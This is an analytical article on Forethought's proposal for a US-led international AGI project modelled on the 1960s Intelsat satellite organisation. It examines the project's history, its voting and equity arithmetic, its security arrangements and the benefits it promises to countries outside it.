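# "Intelsat for AGI": Forethought's proposal for a US-led AGI project that shares benefits with other countries

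## What Intelsat was and why Forethought took it as a model

"Intelsat for AGI" is a plan for the United States and eight allied countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, through an intergovernmental organisation in which the US would hold a majority of the shares. Non-member countries that do not train leading models of their own would get part of the profits, paid access to AI models and a promise that members will not use AI against their sovereignty. The name comes from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

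The research group Forethought published the plan in two steps. In March 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, made the historical case and left the design open. In January 2026, MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) added the design, including percentages and a draft treaty. Both are now part of Forethought's seven-piece *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which also includes MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) and background notes on the UN Charter and on voting rules. Forethought describes most of the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, from a line of research it does not plan to pursue. The 2025 report has no such caveat, so Forethought endorses the history more firmly than the fixed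 shares and the guarantees to outsiders, which date from 2026.

Forethought also changed its definition of AGI. In 2025, the term meant one or more AI models that match the best human performers at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. MacAskill's 2026 definition drops "cognitive" and adds a cost requirement: the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. He calls this a much higher bar than some people have in mind. The definition matters legally because the draft treaty would require members to settle permanent terms within five years of AGI's development, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed.

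### How the satellite organisation worked

In 1961 the US was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight that April, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the race, and in May he announced to Congress two of their suggestions: a moon landing and a global satellite communications system. AT&T, which owned almost all international telephony originating in the US, had already told the regulator in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. According to Forethought, officials disliked this plan because AT&T's medium-altitude satellites needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly the rich countries, where the telephone traffic was. The government wanted to reach the developing world before the Soviet Union did.

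In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress committed the country to building a communications satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" and to taking care that it reached poorer ones. Congress authorised a new for-profit company outside the government for this purpose, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone companies and other carriers could own up to half of it and elected six of its fifteen directors. The other shareholders elected six more, and the President appointed the remaining three. The President also supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments.

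Other countries joined two years later, on 20 August 1964, through two interim agreements. The text, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), reads much like a shareholders' contract. Each signatory had a quota, a single percentage that fixed its share of the costs (estimated at $200 million), its share of the satellites and its number of votes. Negotiators set the quotas by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over two thousand kilometres, which helped the US because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. COMSAT held the American quota and managed the system, contracting out development to other companies.

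No decision could pass against the US, and on ordinary matters the US could decide alone, because a majority of the votes cast was enough if the governing committee could not agree unanimously. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, among them the type of satellite, budgets, charges to users, large contracts and launches. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which in practice meant that the US needed 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the US also needed some European votes. If sixty days passed without a decision on the satellite type, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply. Europe, voting as a bloc, could therefore only delay these decisions, but it could permanently block others, such as those on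 user charges and the terms for newcomers.

Forethought says the US started with a 60.1% share that could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Latecomers could take at most 17% in total, and every original quota would shrink in proportion to make room, so a 60.1% share could fall to 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9%, just short of a majority. The annex to the UK Treaty Series text gives the US 61.0%, and the nineteen quotas it lists add up to exactly 100%. A 61.0% share could fall only to 61 × 0.83 = 50.6%. Forethought's 60.1 looks like 61.0 with the last two digits swapped. Its conclusion still holds with the corrected figure. The US would keep its majority however many countries joined, provided it kept paying its share if costs rose above the first estimate.

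| Signatories | Quota in August 1964 (%) | Quota if latecomers took their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Latecomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed the same as the quotas shrank. Once enough countries had joined, Canada, Australia and Japan together would have fallen short of even the lower threshold, so the US would also have needed a vote from Europe or from a country that joined later. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since according to Forethought the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

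American officials were open about US dominance of Intelsat. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records a meeting at which they told Soviet representatives that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence over the organisation in its early years.

Intelsat built its system quickly, launching its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and completing global coverage in July 1969. According to NASA, that was just days before half a billion people watched the moon landing.

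In return for its favourable terms in 1964, the US had promised to convene a conference on permanent ones, with every party having a chance to shape policy. The signatories aimed to have these in force by January 1970, but the talks ran on until 1971, and the 1964 terms stayed in place until the new agreement took effect in February 1973. Under the permanent rules, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however heavily their country used the system. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the US could still block the first route alone, but it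 needed three other governors to help it block the second. COMSAT also lost the management of the system, after a transition that ended in 1979.

Intelsat's membership spread well beyond the original Western group. China joined in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's government withdrew. But Intelsat lost traffic to domestic satellites, then to regional systems, and then to fibre-optic cables. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat could not charge different customers different prices, poor countries got the same cuts. Rich members lost interest in supporting Intelsat, the Cold War motive had gone, and in 2001 they privatised it.

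### Access without ownership

In the preamble of the 1964 agreement, the signatories declared that all states should have access to the system, and that states "so wishing" could take part in its design, operation and ownership by investing in it. From the beginning, then, a state did not need to own a share of Intelsat to use it. This is the part of the preamble most relevant to Forethought's later offer to outsiders.

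The accompanying Special Agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series, set out how this principle would work. An authorised communications company in a country that had not signed could apply to connect a ground station. The committee judged the application on technical grounds and allotted the station satellite capacity, for which the company paid a charge per unit. The charge covered running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it. The capital portion went to the investors in proportion to their quotas, so members earned money from outsiders' telephone calls. Outsiders had no votes, no share in the surplus and, unlike members, no right to use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the joint system without paying royalties. The committee also had to consider members' quotas when it allotted capacity, which would have favoured investors if capacity ran short. The permanent agreement,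 published in the United Nations Treaty Series, improved outsiders' position somewhat because every applicant paid the same rate for the same kind of use.

In the 1960s, non-members got the right to buy Intelsat's services. MacAskill's 2026 offer adds a share of the profits, but it depends on the outsider's conduct, whereas a country could buy time on Intelsat's satellites without giving up building its own. A telephone network becomes more useful to its owners with every country it reaches, so universal access cost Intelsat's members little and suited American foreign policy. An AI model, by contrast, does not need foreign customers to work. The precedent supports keeping access separate from investment, but it is weak evidence that owners would share when sharing would leave them worse off.

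### The lessons Forethought drew

The broadest lesson Forethought draws from Intelsat is that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and that such a project can achieve what its founders intended. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding and held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. This one success shows that such a project is possible, but not how likely it is to succeed. The partners also took on fairly little risk, since COMSAT had contracted for the first satellite before anyone signed the founding agreement, and armed forces kept separate systems for secret communications.

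The US could have built the network without partners. Its technical lead was large, and investors wanted more COMSAT shares than the $200 million on offer. But it committed to a joint system before consulting any other government, because it wanted a propaganda victory, which imposing a system on others would have spoiled. Forethought infers that the US might again gain by not acting alone, and lists the likely gains: allied talent and resources, more influence over how AI develops, legitimacy, and possibly market power. These are plausible, but they did not motivate the US government in 1961. It shared control to win over the developing world, so the history doesn't show whether a government would do the same to gain foreign engineers.

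Intelsat's record is more directly useful on speed. The US had held no talks with other countries when Congress passed the Act in August 1962, and it had a signed agreement two years later. In February 1964, the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* still described the meeting in Rome as an exchange of views at which the delegates had no authority to negotiate. Forethought attributes the pace partly to American haste and partly to two choices about the talks. The US excluded the UN and developing countries because it feared Soviet delay and a demand for one vote per country. It also settled for interim terms, which let everyone postpone the hardest disagreements.

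The interim terms suited both sides because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept a poor deal in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the US cared most about the early choices anyway. Forethought concedes that with AGI the US may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance to grow. The problem looks even worse for the allies, because a promise to renegotiate once AGI exists would help them only to the extent that they still had bargaining power, and in the scenarios that worry Forethought most they could have very little.

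Weighted voting is the easiest lesson to carry over because it is a matter of institutional design and depends less on the Cold War. Forethought takes the 1964 rules as proof that the US can keep primary control while giving its allies a meaningful say. MacAskill's later split, which gives the US 52%, follows the same pattern. The sixty-day rule shows that the allies had a real but limited say.

Forethought adds that founding a project is also a chance to steer the technology. AT&T would probably have had an international network running sooner if the government had left it alone. The government pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, because these suited poor countries and the military. An AGI project might similarly fund safe applications and forbid dangerous ones. However, a satellite's orbit is easier to choose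 than the abilities of a general-purpose system, and Forethought does not explain how the choice would work.

### Where satellites and AGI differ

Forethought concedes four differences between the two technologies but concludes that none of them rules out Intelsat as a model. The most serious difference concerns military use. Communications satellites had military uses, but the sensitive part of the technology was the rocket, which could also carry a warhead. The 1964 signatories could keep rockets out of the agreement's clause on sharing inventions, which makes an exception for "launchers and launchings". AGI's military uses are harder to separate, because the same model that writes software for a bank could plan a cyberattack. Forethought therefore proposes giving full technological access to only a few founding members, perhaps only the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK,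 Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and less to later members. It also hopes that AI might help monitor how countries use the models. A reader commenting on the forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that any multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might make such a project undesirable. A small membership reduces that risk but makes the project less international.

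The rewards also differ in scale. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do every kind of economically relevant cognitive work. Forethought expects this to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a lot. But if governments care more about being stronger than their rivals than about wealth, a bigger prize gives the leading country more reason to keep it, and no share of the money would compensate the others for being behind. Forethought sees part of this danger, and wants benefits shared broadly so that members do not come to dominate non-members, especially those with nuclear weapons.

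Governments also did much of the satellite work themselves. The US military and NASA developed the early technology, and the US government had a monopoly on launches. By contrast, private companies lead AGI development and own almost all the specialised chips. Congress created COMSAT in 1962, before a market existed, but a government starting an AGI project would have to contract with, direct or displace existing firms. Forethought acknowledges that this makes a project harder to set up unless governments can hire expertise quickly, and it is unsure whether government involvement will grow in time.

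For satellites, the US needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and accept ground stations, but it did not need their technology. For AGI, it relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines that chip factories cannot do without. This gives allies bargaining power and the US a reason to include them. Forethought acknowledges that it also weakens the lesson about speed. The 1964 talks went fast partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with, and stronger partners may hold out for better terms.

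In its 2025 report, Forethought argued that AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes, so a commercial precedent is worth considering alongside the military and scientific ones people usually cite, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. It did not claim that Intelsat is clearly better than either, or that an international project to build AGI is desirable. It allowed that centralising development might be both undesirable and avoidable, which would make the model irrelevant. In Forethought's January 2026 design note, MacAskill tentatively judges an international project both feasible and desirable and names Intelsat as his preferred model. He also takes up membership, voting shares, benefit sharing and enforcement, which the earlier report had left to future work.

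## Who joins the project, who pays and who decides

MacAskill's 2026 design has nine founding members. Five of them, the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are included because they have experience handling secrets together as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because the chip industry depends on these countries. Forethought proposes that a few democracies first form a coalition and then strike a deal with the US, with other countries invited only after that. A bloc would bargain harder than eight separate governments, and a small group would agree faster.

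MacAskill leaves Taiwan, the home of TSMC, off the list of founders to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and might get equity at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories. The project would therefore rely heavily on a supplier without a founder's rights, without knowing whether China would join. MacAskill assumes the US would refuse China as a founder, so the draft treaty invites it as a non-founding member, alongside the EU and companies worth more than $1 trillion.

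Members contribute money, services or products, and accept limits on training their own models. MacAskill's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (computing operations) if the project approves and the member lets inspectors verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The reason, according to another note in Forethought's series, is that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is uncertain whether this is technically feasible.

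The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, and would own the results.

### Equity and costs

The US gets 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%, with each founder investing in proportion to its share. MacAskill does not say how the eight would divide their 15%. The smallest of them could miss out on a seat on the board of governors, which is only open to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight divided the 15% by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well below 1%. Another 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, to pay for successive training runs. The last 10% goes to countries in good standing as part of the offer to outsiders.

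If those countries pay nothing for their 10%, the holders of the other 90% must cover the whole cost, so the US would pay 52/90, or 57.8%, of the cost and receive 52% of the profits. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The US share of a run three times larger would be about $1.7 trillion, compared with $1 trillion if it paid for the ordinary run alone. Sharing costs would therefore give the US a bigger project, but would save it money only if the run were much smaller than MacAskill wants.

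MacAskill wants the project to be larger so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that the extra size would bring AGI sooner. But he argues that far more safety work will become possible once AI systems can do research, so extra time would be most useful after that point.

### Data centres and model weights

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches, in case the US tried to take over the data centres after AGI arrived. If each leader could use a switch alone, they would have much more power than a vote would give them, since even New Zealand could halt the whole project. MacAskill thinks the US might well refuse to agree to this. His fallback, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own some of the chips and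 be able to destroy only those. That would be easier for the US to accept, but a US government that broke the agreement would still have its own chips.

The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be encrypted. Each founder would hold a share of the key, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project could hide the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and give each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Six points determine such a polynomial, so any six founders could recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it from their points.

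If each country held an equal part of the key, any six countries could unlock the weights, with or without the US. A US government that insists on 52% of the votes might object. The method also protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them in some form to run the model, which gives whoever controls the building a chance to copy them. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

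Hadshar also cited these arrangements in her reply to the forum reader who doubted that a multilateral project could keep its technology from spreading. She agreed that the problem was important, but said some spread might be good because it would make power less concentrated. To limit the rest, the project could keep its membership small, demand strong security from contractors and governments, and share encrypted pieces of the weights instead of all the technical information, as Intelsat did with satellites. She added MacAskill's point that countries inside the project would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

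The last point applies only to countries that could otherwise have built such models. Encryption also can't stop engineers from sharing what they know. MacAskill acknowledges that involving more countries makes security harder, so Hadshar's measures reduce the problem but don't remove it.

### Counting the votes

Votes are allocated by equity, as they were in Intelsat, but companies and individuals get no votes. MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting weight fixed in advance because AGI might make very fast population growth possible, including growth in digital citizens. If each person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take control. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become badly disproportionate.

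Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the vote, can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the document that describes how the AI should behave, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding an applicant, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The US can block any of these because everyone else together has 48%.

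The US needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 between them, which brings the founders' total to 67%, a third of a point over the threshold. The founders can therefore overrule everyone else, but only if they are almost unanimous.

This calculation assumes that countries hold and vote all of the equity. If companies buy the 23%, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the US has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. The same could be true at the start, before anyone has bought the 23%. MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since non-members hold some of it.

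| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes (%) | Nine founders' share (%) | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0 | 67.0 | No |
| All except the 10% for good standing | 57.8 | 74.4 | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5 | 87.0 | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6 | 100.0 | Yes |

The US could amend the treaty by itself as long as it has a two-thirds majority. If the 10% carries voting rights, the US loses that majority once other countries buy slightly more than one percentage point of the 23%. Otherwise, it loses the majority once they buy more than 11 points.

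The allies could still be outvoted on major decisions even if countries bought the full 23%. If China bought all of it, China would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined. The US and China together would have 75%, enough to pass major decisions even if every other founder objected.

MacAskill's summary and table would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree. Six of the nine would have to say yes, so any four could block a major decision, however small their shares. But MacAskill leaves this requirement out of his draft treaty, where two thirds of the votes is enough. For the allies, it is probably the most valuable clause in the design, and they would be unwise to sign without it.

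The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes. A reader who commented on the design note thought the Five Eyes alone held that share, and so called the scheme a permanent world dictatorship by those five countries. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%, and they would also be one founder short under the second test. The arrangement is also formally temporary, although MacAskill does not say what happens if the members miss the deadline for permanent terms. But the reader was right that the US can take most decisions against everyone else's wishes, and the draft treaty could let it take the major ones that way too.

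The same reader doubted that China, a Europe alarmed by American ambitions to acquire Greenland, or most other countries would accept this. Forethought's design note already describes the small membership as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill defends it on grounds of feasibility, assuming that no such project can work without the US and that the US would not accept less influence. He tells other governments that they will have even less control, and might lose all power, if the US builds AGI alone. They could prefer the project to an American monopoly for that reason and still reject the first terms offered.

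### Would several leaders prevent autocracy?

MacAskill and Hadshar care about the number of governments because, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In a footnote, they give what they call a very simplified model of the danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance that the leader tries to make it autocratic. If the leaders of *n* countries would all have to cooperate, the chance is 0.2^n, which is 0.16% for four countries.

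The multiplication is valid only if the leaders' impulses are independent, and they may not be, because political movements cross borders. Suppose that one time in ten, a wave of authoritarian politics raises each leader's chance of being authoritarian to 80%, and that the chance is otherwise 13.3%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four are authoritarian is now 4.1%, about 26 times the original figure. In a comment on the forum copy of MacAskill and Hadshar's note, Ebenezer Dukakis argued that citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so a group of democracies could turn into a single electorate "with a single point of failure". But 4.1% is still much lower than 20%, so the case for a coalition holds even with a fair amount of correlation.

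The voting rules are a bigger difficulty, because the number of members matters less than the number whose consent the project needs. For ordinary decisions *n* is one, since only the US has to agree, and the model's estimate is again 20%. For major decisions *n* is also one if companies hold the equity for sale and there is no founders' test. With the test, six leaders would have to cooperate, and the estimate falls to 0.0064% if they are independent. A leader bent on a coup might ignore the votes anyway, and the allies would then have to rely on the kill switches and the divided weights.

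MacAskill later gave a better argument, which does not depend on the arithmetic. In an interview recorded in February 2026 (80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, 2026), Rob Wiblin asked him whether such a project would be a perfect set-up for a power grab. MacAskill called this "the main worry" and conceded "a huge tension" with his opposition to concentrated power. But he said that countries writing an AI's constitution together would all want it to forbid the AI from helping an American leader overthrow democracy in the US. In the draft treaty this is a major decision, and MacAskill gives the example of a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. The protection would still depend on training the AI to follow the rule and on stopping the US from retraining it later.

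### Why the US and its allies might agree

The US would keep day-to-day control and gain a near-monopoly on AGI. MacAskill says it would also share the costs and could more easily recruit both foreign engineers who might otherwise hesitate to help the US dominate them and American engineers who might be reluctant to work for a purely national government project. He thinks recruiting these Americans could matter most under a president unpopular with AI researchers. The largest gain may be in chips, because members could give the project priority, encourage ASML and TSMC to expand, and perhaps reserve the most advanced chips for it alone.

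The allies could also make threats. The chip countries could withhold equipment from the US or offer it to China. Others could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or buy up chips and release them only to an international project. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these threats are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close and fear losing all power. He thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the US would be giving up so little. But if weak threats are enough to win a concession, the allies would probably gain little from it.

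The allies could also threaten to build AGI themselves, in what MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European venture that broke Boeing's dominance in airliners. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models, and that these countries' sovereignty depends on doing so. If they are right, the threat is somewhat credible. But their blueprint is a plan by researchers, and MacAskill estimates that these countries would soon have to match training runs costing $1 trillion.

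MacAskill thinks an international project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks they will more likely see AI as just another technology like electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would matter more to them and extreme threats less.

### Pax Silica

The closest existing grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Its first seven signatories were Singapore, Israel and five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders (the US, UK, Japan, South Korea and Australia). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories as of August 2026. Germany joined in June, but Canada is only an observer and New Zealand is not on the list.

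Members of Pax Silica commit to far less than the founding members would under MacAskill's proposal. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US. He finds few tangible results so far, but considers it the best available way to advance American technological leadership. A non-binding declaration cannot forbid signatories from training frontier models, and Bean describes nothing that gives partners a vote on American AI.

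In November 2026, ten of the partners went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the same five prospective founders, along with India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

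Pax Silica shows that the US is willing to organise allies around AI hardware, and it could make later talks easier. But Bean describes it as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the US makes separate agreements with each partner. MacAskill wants the allies to unite before they negotiate, and separate agreements give them less reason to do so.

### The alternatives, and MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill compares his plan with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project under the UN. He expects that, compared with the American project, an international one would limit any one country's power, have more legitimacy and share more benefits. It might also have a larger lead, because members would pool their resources. But bureaucracy could make it fall behind competitors or mishandle a dangerous system. He told Wiblin that the comparison with an American project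 matters most, because that is probably what the world would have had if it hadn't set up an international one.

A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill rejects it as less feasible, vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian states. MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was still 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project, which are meant to guard against autocracy.

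He is least sure about private development. A single project would probably have better security and, if it reduced racing, more time to deal with risks, but it would also concentrate power and could slow innovation. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a private AGI might obey its company's chief executive, and that governments have more experience restraining political power. They also expect the government to step in eventually, and in haste. One forum reader objected that no democracy's leaders have ever had the chance to gain so much power so quickly. Another defended the plan, arguing that one company might get far ahead of its rivals, and that the heads of several American AI companies could be more of a clique than the heads of several governments.

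MacAskill tentatively ranks the international project first among the feasible options. He hesitates mainly because it would be unusual, could become bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In a footnote, he says he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly muted, which would make it harder for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

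## What countries outside the project are promised

Most of the world would start outside the project. In Forethought's design note, MacAskill proposes that these countries benefit from it if they are "in good standing". Under his draft treaty, this means that a non-member has verifiably not tried to train an AI model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. MacAskill wants countries that could steal the model weights or cut corners on safety to gain from the project, so that they have less reason to do either. He also thinks that letting non-members benefit is fairer.

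In return, the country gets a fraction of the profits. It can buy access to the models the project chooses to open up, and it can trade in products developed by AI. Members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase MacAskill doesn't explain.

A country that fails either condition gets none of these benefits, and members stop all AI-related trade with it. Once AI can do nearly every kind of work, most goods and services might count as AI-related, so the penalty could grow from a ban on chips and software into something close to a general embargo. MacAskill also wants supplier countries to promise not to sell to such countries, which he says might include China and Russia. The sovereignty promise covers "any country", but MacAskill lists it among the benefits that a country loses if it is not in good standing. Read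 literally, this would leave members free to use AI against such a country.

MacAskill's summary table describes a slightly different bargain. A country qualifies by agreeing to stop training frontier models, and the table doesn't mention attacks on members. Access to the models is "cheap" but "restricted", whereas the draft treaty leaves the price open. The country also gets a share of equity instead of a fraction of the profits. Equity belongs to its owner and normally carries votes, while members could stop paying out a fraction of the profits. The draft treaty is unclear about which it offers, since a later clause reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing.

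Member countries get all the same benefits, plus a return on their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. MacAskill's example of a frontier chip is Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. A non-member in good standing could therefore pay to use the project's AI but could not buy the hardware to run comparable models itself. Many countries can buy such chips today and would lose that access unless they joined. Members face much the same limit on training as non-members, so a rich country would probably stay out only if it objected to the project's other rules or the members refused to admit it.

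### What the profit share is worth

Countries in good standing would divide half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. If all 184 United Nations members other than the nine founders qualify, and their combined population is about 7.4 billion, each would get 5%/184, or 0.027%, of the profits, plus 5% multiplied by its share of that population. China, with about 1.4 billion people, would get 0.027 + 5 × 1.4/7.4 = 0.97%. The table shows the resulting amounts if the project made $1 trillion a year, using rounded populations.

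| Country | Population | Share of profits (%) | Payment per year | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.01 | $10.1 billion | $7 |
| China | 1.4 billion | 0.97 | $9.7 billion | $7 |
| Nigeria | 235 million | 0.19 | $1.9 billion | $8 |
| Iceland | 400,000 | 0.027 | $274 million | about $700 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.027 | $272 million | about $27,000 |

The offer would transform Tuvalu but make little difference to China, where $9.7 billion is roughly 0.05% of yearly output. This is a problem for a scheme meant to influence countries that could build or steal advanced AI. Profits could be much larger, though. At $50 trillion a year, China's share would be nearly $350 a person.

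The sums also depend on which countries share the 10%. The founders may be entitled to part of it too, since members receive the same benefits as non-members in good standing. If all 193 UN members shared it, China's share would fall to about 0.88%. MacAskill doesn't say whether a country's share would go to the others if it failed to qualify.

China could get much more by investing. If the 10% is free, investors would pay about $11 billion towards a $1 trillion training run for each percentage point of the remaining equity. Five points would cost China about $56 billion per run and bring in $50 billion a year on the same profits. China would also get votes, a seat on the board and access to frontier chips.

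### Who would qualify today

When MacAskill set the line at 10^27 FLOP, it was above every publicly known training run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question opened four months earlier, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about half that amount. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, also lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it has no estimate for most of the leading American models of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), puts one run at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and thinks it was probably the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is an outsider's inference from hardware, but if it is right, an American company has already crossed the line.

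Estimates for Chinese models are far lower. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the limit, and gives a speculative 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025. It has no figure for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, but a rough calculation is possible. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process that token). *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the earlier model had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters for the newer model. To reach 10^27 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 1,600 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as K2, so K3 is almost certainly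 well below the limit, even allowing for extra computing in later stages of training.

China could therefore meet the training condition now without giving anything up. Export controls keep the most advanced chips from its developers, and Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that one large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

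But limiting training compute is a poor way to limit a model's abilities. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was only four to five months behind the best American models, based on preliminary scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A country could stay that close to the frontier and remain in good standing. The limit would start to bind later. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a developer starting from Qwen3-Max's level would reach 10^27 FLOP in spring 2028.

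The project could lower the threshold before then. MacAskill expects it to change the threshold as algorithms improve, which is sensible, but he doesn't list this among the major decisions. If it is an ordinary decision, the US could lower the threshold alone, and a country could then be in breach without having changed anything.

The test on attacks is harder to apply. MacAskill doesn't define a cyberattack or say how far back the test goes, and if ordinary espionage counts, many governments would fail. He also doesn't say whether a company's conduct counts against its country. scaling01 mentions that Anthropic has traced "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses a stronger model's output to train its own, to Chinese labs. Members could treat these as aggression by China or as a commercial dispute.

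MacAskill uses the word "verifiably" but describes no inspections for non-members. Available estimates suggest that nearly every country would pass the training test, but on a strict reading none would, because nobody could verify the result.

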